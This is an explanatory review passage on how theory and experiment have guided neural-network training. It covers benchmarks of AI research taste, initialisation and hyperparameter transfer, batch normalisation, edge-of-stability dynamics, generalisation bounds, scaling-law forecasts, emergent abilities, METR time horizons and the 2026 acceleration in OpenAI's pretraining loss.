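Shazeer's unexplained layer has proved unusually robust. It was among the few changes that helped throughout the tests by Fedus and colleagues. Its wide adoption since then is better evidence, because Shazeer was one of those colleagues and had developed the layer with the same software. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood, and looks for them in how the layer affects the course of training. A recipe can evidently be reliable for years before anyone explains it, but without an explanation, engineers can find out whether it is reliable only by trying it.

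### Can a machine have the skill?

If training networks is largely a matter of choosing good experiments and reading the results correctly, an AI system might learn to do it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

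They measured efficiency by computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

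Everyone in this test had to describe experiments in words, which may have kept them from using tacit skill. When Jaffe and Sherburn let an earlier model, Opus 4.8, write and run its own code, its efficiency hardly changed. There was no such comparison for the human experts, who may have lost more than the models did by not handling the code themselves. If so, the result somewhat overstates how well the models did relative to the experts.

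The experts were better than the models at telling real improvements from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a strong model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When the scoring method was hidden on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models tested also fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

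In another test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. So they could choose experiments efficiently while still being fairly poor at predicting their results.

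The models' skill was also mostly in using existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined known methods, so it seems possible to do very well at this sort of research without inventing anything.

Choosing what to study is a different skill, and AI models seem to be worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the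 broad directions but were far behind on the specific approaches. This test counts a good idea as a failure if no human group pursued it, so it is a better measure of how closely models share researchers' taste than of how good the models' own taste is.

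## Has theory guided practice, and how often were its explanations wrong?

A good deal of theory already existed when Rahimi and LeCun quarrelled. Some of it had led engineers to techniques, some was meant to explain techniques they were already using, and some described how training should behave but turned out to be wrong about real networks.

### Keeping signals the right size

One clear success of theory is a rule for choosing a network's random starting weights. A signal passing through 30 layers is multiplied 30 times, so it nearly vanishes if each layer shrinks it a little and becomes extremely large if each layer enlarges it.

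Suppose a neuron receives n inputs and its weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Its total is z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The variances of the terms add up:

Var(z) = nσ² × (mean square of the inputs)

With σ² = 1/n, the total z is on average as large as the inputs. But many networks then replace negative totals with zero. Since z is as likely to be negative as positive, this halves the mean square, so σ² has to be 2/n to compensate. With 1/n, the mean square would shrink to less than a billionth of its original value over 30 layers.

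Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule based on this kind of reasoning in 2010, and Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added the factor of two in 2015. When He's group tried a 30-layer network, training stalled with the older rule but worked with theirs. The 30-layer network was still less accurate than a shallower one, so the calculation had shown how to start training a deep network but not whether the extra layers would improve accuracy.

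The derivation holds only before training starts, because training makes the weights depend on each other. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended the reasoning to training itself, to work out how to set hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses, such as the learning rate. Trying many settings on a very large model costs too much, so engineers tune a small model and guess the large model's settings from it. The guess can be bad. In one of the paper's tests, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the layers grew from 256 neurons to 8,192.

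Their simplest example shows why. A network has one input, n neurons and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x

Under the usual rules, each u starts with variance 1 and each v with variance 1/n, so the sum starts at about 1 in size. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v, where θ depends on the error. The output then contains the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is roughly θn, so the same step changes the output 32 times as much with 8,192 neurons as with 256. Lowering the learning rate everywhere would prevent this, but other parts of the network, such as a language model's representations of words, would then hardly change during training. Yang and colleagues instead give each group of weights its own starting size and learning rate, which depend on the width. In the example, the v's get a learning rate of 1/n, and the term becomes roughly θ at any width.

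Engineers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run, and the result was about as good as a published model twice its size. The comparison with a version they retrained using the original settings was imperfect, because that version differed by mistake in one part of its design and used less precise arithmetic. But in two other tests, on translation and on the language model BERT, training diverged when they copied settings under the usual rules.

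The method does not transfer settings that control overfitting, and experiments, but not theory, support copying settings to networks with more layers. Yang and colleagues also could not explain why, as a network gets wider, its best settings stop changing long before its loss stops improving. If both stopped at the same width, there would be no reason to train the larger model. So even here, the theory produced a useful technique without fully explaining why it is useful.

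### Batch normalisation

Good starting weights set the size of the signals once, while batch normalisation (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*) resets it at every training step. For each neuron, it takes the values across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The network then multiplies the results by one trained number and adds another, so it can restore the original scale if that works better. An image network with batch normalisation reached the same accuracy as the original in one fourteenth of the training steps.

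Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by reducing what they called internal covariate shift, a distribution shift inside the network. Each layer's inputs change as the layers before it learn, so it has to keep readjusting. Holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady should reduce the shift. Most researchers accepted this explanation. Rahimi used it in his alchemy speech as an example of something people repeated without evidence.

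Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalisation works by keeping the inputs to later layers stable. They trained a plain image network, one with batch normalisation, and one with random noise added immediately after each normalisation. The noise changed the mean and variance of the values by different amounts at every step, making the inputs to later layers less stable than in the plain network. If the explanation were right, the noise should have destroyed the benefit of normalisation, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one. The plain network could not train at all with the same noise.

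Because the mean and variance may be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second definition of internal covariate shift. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the earlier layers, and computed it again. A large difference means that the layer's task has changed. By this measure, normalised networks often had more internal covariate shift than those without normalisation. The contrast was greatest in a simplified 25-layer network that only took weighted sums. When it was normalised, the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated, whereas they barely differed without normalisation. The normalised network still trained far better.

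These two experiments are strong evidence against the original explanation. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. When the loss is smoother, its slope at one point, the gradient, is a better guide to its slope further ahead, so training can safely take larger steps. Early in training, the gradient changed up to about a hundred times less along its own direction in the normalised network than in the plain one. Some other kinds of normalisation left the layers' inputs less stable than in the plain network, but they helped training about as much as batch normalisation and also smoothed the loss.

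*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, also from 2018, offers another explanation, that normalisation helps because it lets training adjust the length and direction of a neuron's list of weights separately.

### Training at the edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) cast doubt on the smoothness explanation by measuring the loss along the path that training takes. Its experiments mostly used plain gradient descent, with the whole training set at every step. On a bowl-shaped loss, this method diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. For example, the one-weight loss 5w² has a curvature of 10, so η must stay below 0.2. With many weights, the limit applies to the curvature in the steepest-sided direction, called the sharpness. Standard theory assumed that the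 sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, which would guarantee that every step lowers the loss.

Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there or just above. The loss jumps up and down from step to step but still falls in the long run. They saw this in many kinds of network, including a small transformer. A learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η would make training much slower. In one image network, the sharpness would then climb from about 6 to 2,228, so the learning rate would have to stay below 0.0009 and training would take at least 16,600 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

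The sharpness ended up near 2/η with or without batch normalisation, so the normalised networks were not following a smoother path. In one of their experiments, Santurkar and colleagues had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. Over the length of a single step, the difference between normalised and unnormalised networks disappeared. Cohen and colleagues grant that the smoothness over the longer distance may explain why normalised networks tolerate larger learning rates. Batch normalisation kept working even though its first explanation failed and its second came into doubt.

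Cohen and colleagues had shown that the standard theory was wrong about real networks, but had not explained why training survives when the theory implies that it should diverge. A small example illustrates a later explanation. Suppose the loss is ½ax², where training can change both x and the curvature a. The slope with respect to a is ½x², so every step lowers a, whichever side of zero x is on. Start with x = 1, a = 21 and η = 0.1, so that the limit 2/η is 20. At first x jumps back and forth across zero and grows in size, which makes a fall faster. After ten steps x has reached 1.8 and a has dropped below 20, so x shrinks from then on.

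Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a general method. Instead of following every oscillation, they average them out, and the average gradient is then approximately

∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)

where S is the sharpness and σ² the variance of the oscillations. The second term pushes training towards flatter regions, more strongly when the oscillations are larger. There is only one value of σ² that would hold the sharpness at 2/η, so they could solve for it and predict the smooth path that training follows on average. The predictions closely matched the long-term paths of real networks, both for gradient descent and for RMSProp, an optimiser related to Adam.

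The derivation is informal and covers training on the whole dataset at once, whereas engineers use small random batches. It also assumes that the sharpness tends to rise, which nobody has explained. Even so, it is unusually good theory for this field, because it predicts numbers that researchers can compare with a training run.

### A wrong proof and a surprisingly good bound

Most older optimisation theory concerns convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural network losses are not convex, but theorists still hoped that a method proved to work on convex problems would be a sensible choice for harder ones.

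The optimiser Adam was published in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems. Four years later, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and gave a simple counterexample. The optimiser adjusts one number, x, between −1 and 1. The slope is 10 at every third step and −1 at the other two. These add up to 8, so x should go down to −1. But Adam divides each slope by an estimate of how large recent slopes have been. If that estimate has a very short memory, the large slope moves x down by about 1 times the learning rate, while the two small ones move it up by about 0.7 and 1 times the learning rate. So x drifts up to 1, the worst possible value.

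Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can fail on some convex problems, even with the long memory of past gradients that engineers usually give it. They also proposed a corrected version, but most engineers went on using Adam or its close relative AdamW. Adam's success evidently had not depended on its original convergence proof, and engineers learned little about their own networks from the proof's failure.

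Convex theory has done better with learning-rate schedules, the plans for changing the learning rate during training. The common cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually along a curve. A newer one keeps it constant, then lowers it to zero in a "cooldown" near the end, when the loss suddenly drops. Engineers found both by experiment. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss curves of language models with a mathematical upper limit on the loss in convex problems. The curves have almost the same shape, including the sudden drop.

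Their formulas suggest a reason for the benefit of the cooldown. With a constant learning rate and T steps, the limit on the remaining loss is

(DG/√T) × √(1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T−1))

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and G is the largest size of the gradient. The sum under the root grows without end, roughly like the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes that growth. For 100,000 steps with a cooldown over the last fifth, the limit comes out about a quarter lower.

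Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to work out how to change the learning rate when extending a training run, and how to convert the best rate for one schedule into the best rate for another. Both methods noticeably improved results in language models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, which are small by current standards.

It is unclear why the theory fits. It assumes a convex loss, which these models do not have, and a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which trained them. Other researchers explain the same sudden drop by picturing the loss as a river valley, in which a high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the walls. Schaipp and colleagues' formula predicts well but is false of the networks if read literally, much like the formulas Shmueli discussed. An engineer can use it, but has no guarantee that it will hold for a different kind of model.

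### Why large networks do not just memorise

Theorists of learning had long tried to explain why a model that fits its training data should also predict new data. Their usual answer was that the model comes from a limited class. If a class contains only simple rules, one of them is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck. This led to bounds of the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity of the class

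In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that such bounds are useless for ordinary neural networks. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. A standard network with 1.6 million parameters still learned the random label of every training photograph. It classified 9.8% of the test photographs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the training photographs perfectly, but it classified 86% of the test photographs correctly. The researchers used the same learning rate for both, and training on random labels took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories.

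Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of complexity, is how well the best model in a class can match random labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 for a class that can match any labels, so the bound guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%. Any bound that depends only on the training error and the class has a similar problem. It must be the same for the two networks, since both fit their training data perfectly and come from the same class. One has a test error of 14% and the other of 90%, so a bound that covers both must be at least 90%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reverses the argument by pointing out that if the class had been simple, the network would have failed to fit the random labels.

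The techniques that engineers add to prevent overfitting helped the networks generalise, but they can't be the main reason the networks did so. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two of these techniques, test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%.

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they called double descent, which seemed equally hard to reconcile with the textbooks. As statisticians expected, a model's test error first falls as it gets more parameters, then rises because of overfitting. But the error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, and it falls again as more are added.

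A linear model shows how this can happen. With 100 examples and 100 parameters, usually exactly one setting of the parameters fits every example, and it may need huge weights to fit the noise. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights. The larger model can therefore give the smoother fit.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required new theory. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, and simple models show all the same effects. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that increases with the power. It can fit pure noise exactly, but it fits a straight line when the data lie on one. A method's preference among solutions matters, and counting the solutions it could express doesn't measure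 that preference.

Wilson also points to a bound that takes the preference into account. In simplified form, it is

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and P is the weight given to a network before seeing the data. Networks with shorter descriptions get more weight, so a network that compresses to C bits has a P of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits can do at most about eight percentage points worse on new photographs than on the training ones. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs at least 3.3 bits for each, or about 166,000 bits, which pushes the bound above 100%. The bound can therefore separate the two networks in the experiment, which the older bounds could not.

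The strength of such a guarantee depends on how far a network compresses, and some real networks compress remarkably well. Wilson cites a guarantee that, with 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such large networks are simple, and Wilson's argument is stronger on this point. But the bound applies to a network after training, so it doesn't explain why training finds a network that compresses well. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress better. The guarantee also covers only new data from the same source as the training data, so it would not have protected the pneumonia patients.

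One proposed explanation for why networks generalise is that training finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights keep the loss low. Such weights need less precision, so they take fewer bits to store. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness depends on how the network is written down. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by w₂. Making w₁ ten times larger and w₂ ten times smaller changes none of its outputs. But if the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvature with respect to w₂ rises from 2 at the point (1, 1) to 200 at (10, 0.1). The same network can be flat or sharp, so flatness alone cannot explain why it generalises. Wilson accepts the objection but thinks flatness still matters, because flat solutions take up more of the space of possible weights and are easier to find. In one experiment he cites, researchers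 drew weights at random until some fit the data, and these networks generalised about as well as those trained in the ordinary way. If that holds more widely, the details of gradient descent matter less than many theorists supposed.

### How representative are these cases?

These examples can't show how often theory is wrong. People remember batch normalisation because its explanation was popular and failed dramatically. An untested explanation is never counted as a failure, and a dull but correct one rarely gets its own paper. The successes are a biased sample too. Hyperparameter transfer is well known because it saves money, but nobody has tried to measure whether most theorems about networks are useful.

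Internal covariate shift was Ioffe and Szegedy's plausible explanation for a technique that worked, and the technique's success seemed to confirm it. Three years passed before anyone published the noise experiment, although it needed only standard networks and a common dataset. This case fits well with Trout's worry that a feeling of understanding stops people from looking further. The rules for starting weights and learning rates were harder to get wrong in this way because they gave definite numbers, and an engineer who used the wrong ones would soon see training fail.

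The history also partly supports both sides of the alchemy dispute. Batch normalisation, Adam and the learning-rate schedules all worked before anyone could explain them, as LeCun would expect. But showing that a widely accepted explanation was wrong required simple experiments of the kind Rahimi had asked for.

Theory has guided practice mostly in training, by helping engineers decide how large the signals in a network should be, how big a step to take, and when to lower the learning rate. An engineer who knows all of this theory can train a network with less compute and still not know which patterns in the data the network has learned to use.

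## How far can a model's performance be forecast without explaining it?

Before engineers spend months training a large language model, they usually have a good idea of the loss it will reach, because they have fitted a scaling law to smaller models, as the makers of Comet did. Theorists have proposed several explanations for the shape of the scaling curve, but the forecast doesn't depend on any of them.

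A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to the average and one given 10% contributes 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

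### A forecast of the loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author was the physicist Jared Kaplan, described how the loss falls as a power of a model's size, its data or its compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and combined size and data in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents a and b set how quickly these two terms shrink.

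Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the five constants again from about 240 of Hoffmann's results, which they read off a published graph:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.3572 + 0.3557, or about 2.530. Hoffmann's group also built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The last two terms then shrink to 0.0815 and 0.0752, and the forecast is 1.974. This forecast is an extrapolation, because the largest models in the fit had only about 16 billion parameters. It means that with 4,900 times as much compute, the typical probability given to the right token should rise from about 8% to 14%.

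Besiroglu and colleagues had to redo the fit because Hoffmann's group had mistakenly averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best constants. For the small model, the original constants give almost the same forecast, 2.531. For Chinchilla they give 1.921, and the gap keeps growing for larger models. If model size and data grow together, reaching a loss of 1.886 takes about 100 times Chinchilla's compute under the corrected formula, but only about 3 times under the original.

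Forecasts can diverge without anyone making a mistake, because different curves can fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found this effect in scaling laws. For four published sets of results, they looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

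Some forecasts have been very accurate. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss on a sample of the company's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction. The small models used the same methods as the large one, which probably helped a great deal. This was also a single forecast, and OpenAI could choose whether to publish it.

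### From loss to abilities

A forecast of a language model's loss doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do, such as answering questions or writing programs. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as performance on a task that is no better than chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance. Someone who had only the small models' scores would have had no warning of the rise.

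Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. A pass mark can have the same effect, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a score that rises smoothly with model size still crosses the mark at one point.

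This explains some of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports testing models on multiple-choice exam questions with two smoother measures, one of which was the probability a model gave to the correct option. Both measures, like ordinary accuracy, began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained on addition from different random seeds. Their scores fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure, so chance may decide whether a network of a given size acquires the ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to how Schaeffer's group counted jumps. By their criterion, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would not count as emergence.

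Schaeffer's argument helps a forecaster who can find a smooth measure in advance and knows how to convert it into the result people care about. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a simple conversion works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related performance to loss by a formula of the form

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

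where x is the loss on held-out text and y the performance on the task. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed the trend closely. On some of the others, performance fell as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Other tasks had no visible trend, or so much noise that a trend was of little use, and a few had a sudden breakthrough.

The trends also depended on details that seem minor. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on code instead of web text. For three of ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects, the trends differed in shape between the projects. One of these differences arose because the models in one project covered too small a range of losses to show a trend. Lourie and colleagues note that their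 evidence comes from only two projects and that better measurement might make such forecasts more reliable. They want a theory that explains exactly when scaling is unpredictable.

According to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as their pretraining data are the same, even when the models differ in size, design and tokenizer. An engineer who changes the data therefore has reason to distrust a curve that predicts ability from loss if it was fitted to models trained on the old data, though she can't tell from this finding whether it will predict too high or too low.

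### Forecasting success on a single task

A task in these studies is usually a whole set of questions, and a score of 80% on the set doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes a way to forecast success on individual questions. It rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model assigns the ratings, which run from 0 to 5 in the version that *Scales++* (2025) describes. The researchers then use past results to work out what level of each demand the tested model can handle.

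Suppose a question about drug doses rates 4 for scientific knowledge and 2 for arithmetic, and the model can usually manage level 3 in knowledge and level 4 in arithmetic. It will probably fail and, judging by the ratings, lack of knowledge will be the reason. Someone could test this by supplying the missing facts, which should lower the demand for knowledge and make success more likely. The method also rates how hard a question is to guess, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by luck. Its forecasts work well on new questions, including those from new benchmarks.

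These forecasts come closer to an explanation than a single average does, because they show what makes a question hard for a model. But they don't explain how the network does what it can do, and a demand missing from the list could still make it fail. They would also be a poor guide to rare harmful behaviour, since predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly is different from predicting whether it will misuse an ability it has.

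METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

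METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a horizon of about seven hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the original trend correctly predicted growth while underestimating it by a large factor.

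At the new rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so the same exercise gives about 270 hours for November 2027. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such figures depend on METR's estimates of human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. This could happen if, for instance, METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data. No reanalysis of past results can show whether the slope will stay the same next year.

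### The change of pace in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on abilities a model gains from learning to predict a huge amount of data. He also released the company's record of how well its models predict. It gives the loss on held-out OpenAI code for 13 base models, meaning models before the later stages of training that turn them into assistants.

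Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The factor of seven depends on the fitting method, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

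At the end of 2025, a line through the earlier models would have implied a fall in loss of about 0.02 over the coming year. On METR's second line, the loss fell by nearly 0.12 between February and November alone. The earlier points showed no sign of this, so a more careful fit wouldn't have helped.

A scaling formula predicts the loss a given method will reach with a given amount of data and model size. OpenAI's engineers may well have used such a formula to forecast each new model, as they had for GPT-4. But it doesn't predict when a company will train a larger model or find a better method, and outsiders couldn't have used it because they didn't know the models' sizes.

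The formula makes the acceleration more surprising. In the worked example, making Chinchilla ten times as large with ten times the data lowers the loss by 0.088, and doing the same again lowers it by only 0.039. If labs increase size and data at a steady percentage rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly. Cotra and colleagues also note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. So OpenAI must have increased its inputs much faster than before or changed its methods, unless the measurements are misleading. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish between the first two possibilities.

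### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he objects to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries tasks and successful attempts are rewarded.

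OpenAI's models support the first objection. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually guarantees some level of capability but doesn't limit how capable a model can be.

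Comparing losses between companies is even harder. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss depends on how a model splits text into tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each is harder. The post also notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models became far more capable.

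The two measures diverged in the other direction in 2026. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens, for instance by working through a problem before they answer. The indexes allow models to do this, but the loss doesn't measure the gain. The hypothesis fits Kaplan's figures well, since o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o mainly in having learned to reason at length.

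Pachocki could still be right that pretraining provides much of a model's ability. But anyone who forecasts capability from loss has to assume that later training stays about the same, which has not been true since 2024.

### When should a trend break?

Engineers fit a scaling law to experiments in which they chose the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D), so they can use it to predict how the loss would change if they doubled the data. By Woodward's standard, the law is a modest explanation, because it describes the result of an intervention. A trend over calendar time doesn't meet that standard, because nobody can intervene on the date, which is only a proxy for what companies did in the meantime.

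Both lack an account of when they will fail. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because some had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. All five models had very little training data for their size, but the researchers couldn't explain why the losses were so high. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which uses results from the same experiments, also leaves out the runs with the least data, but gives a reason. In its theory, the power law describes only models that have trained for long enough, so short runs shouldn't fit the curve. The theory doesn't specify the minimum training length, and the researchers chose the cut-off partly by checking where the fit was best.

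Explanations of this kind are rougher for capabilities but can still be useful. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability at about the time companies began to train models to reason. Progress on the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks, did not speed up. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If that is right, progress on the fourth measure should speed up when companies start to train for it, a change that nobody could have predicted by extending its straight trend line.

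The timing of breaks in capability trends may also help identify their cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, because each company sped up only once and by a similar amount. Some people instead attribute the second break to AI systems that help with AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, each break was a one-time increase in pace, with no reason to expect another soon.

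The faster fall in OpenAI's loss also has several possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived at once. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and Techkoll reports METR's view that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had never levelled off as OpenAI's had. This gives gw's argument some support. Another possibility is that AI is already speeding up research on pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of such advances as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The break may also be partly an artefact, since the sample of held-out code is small.

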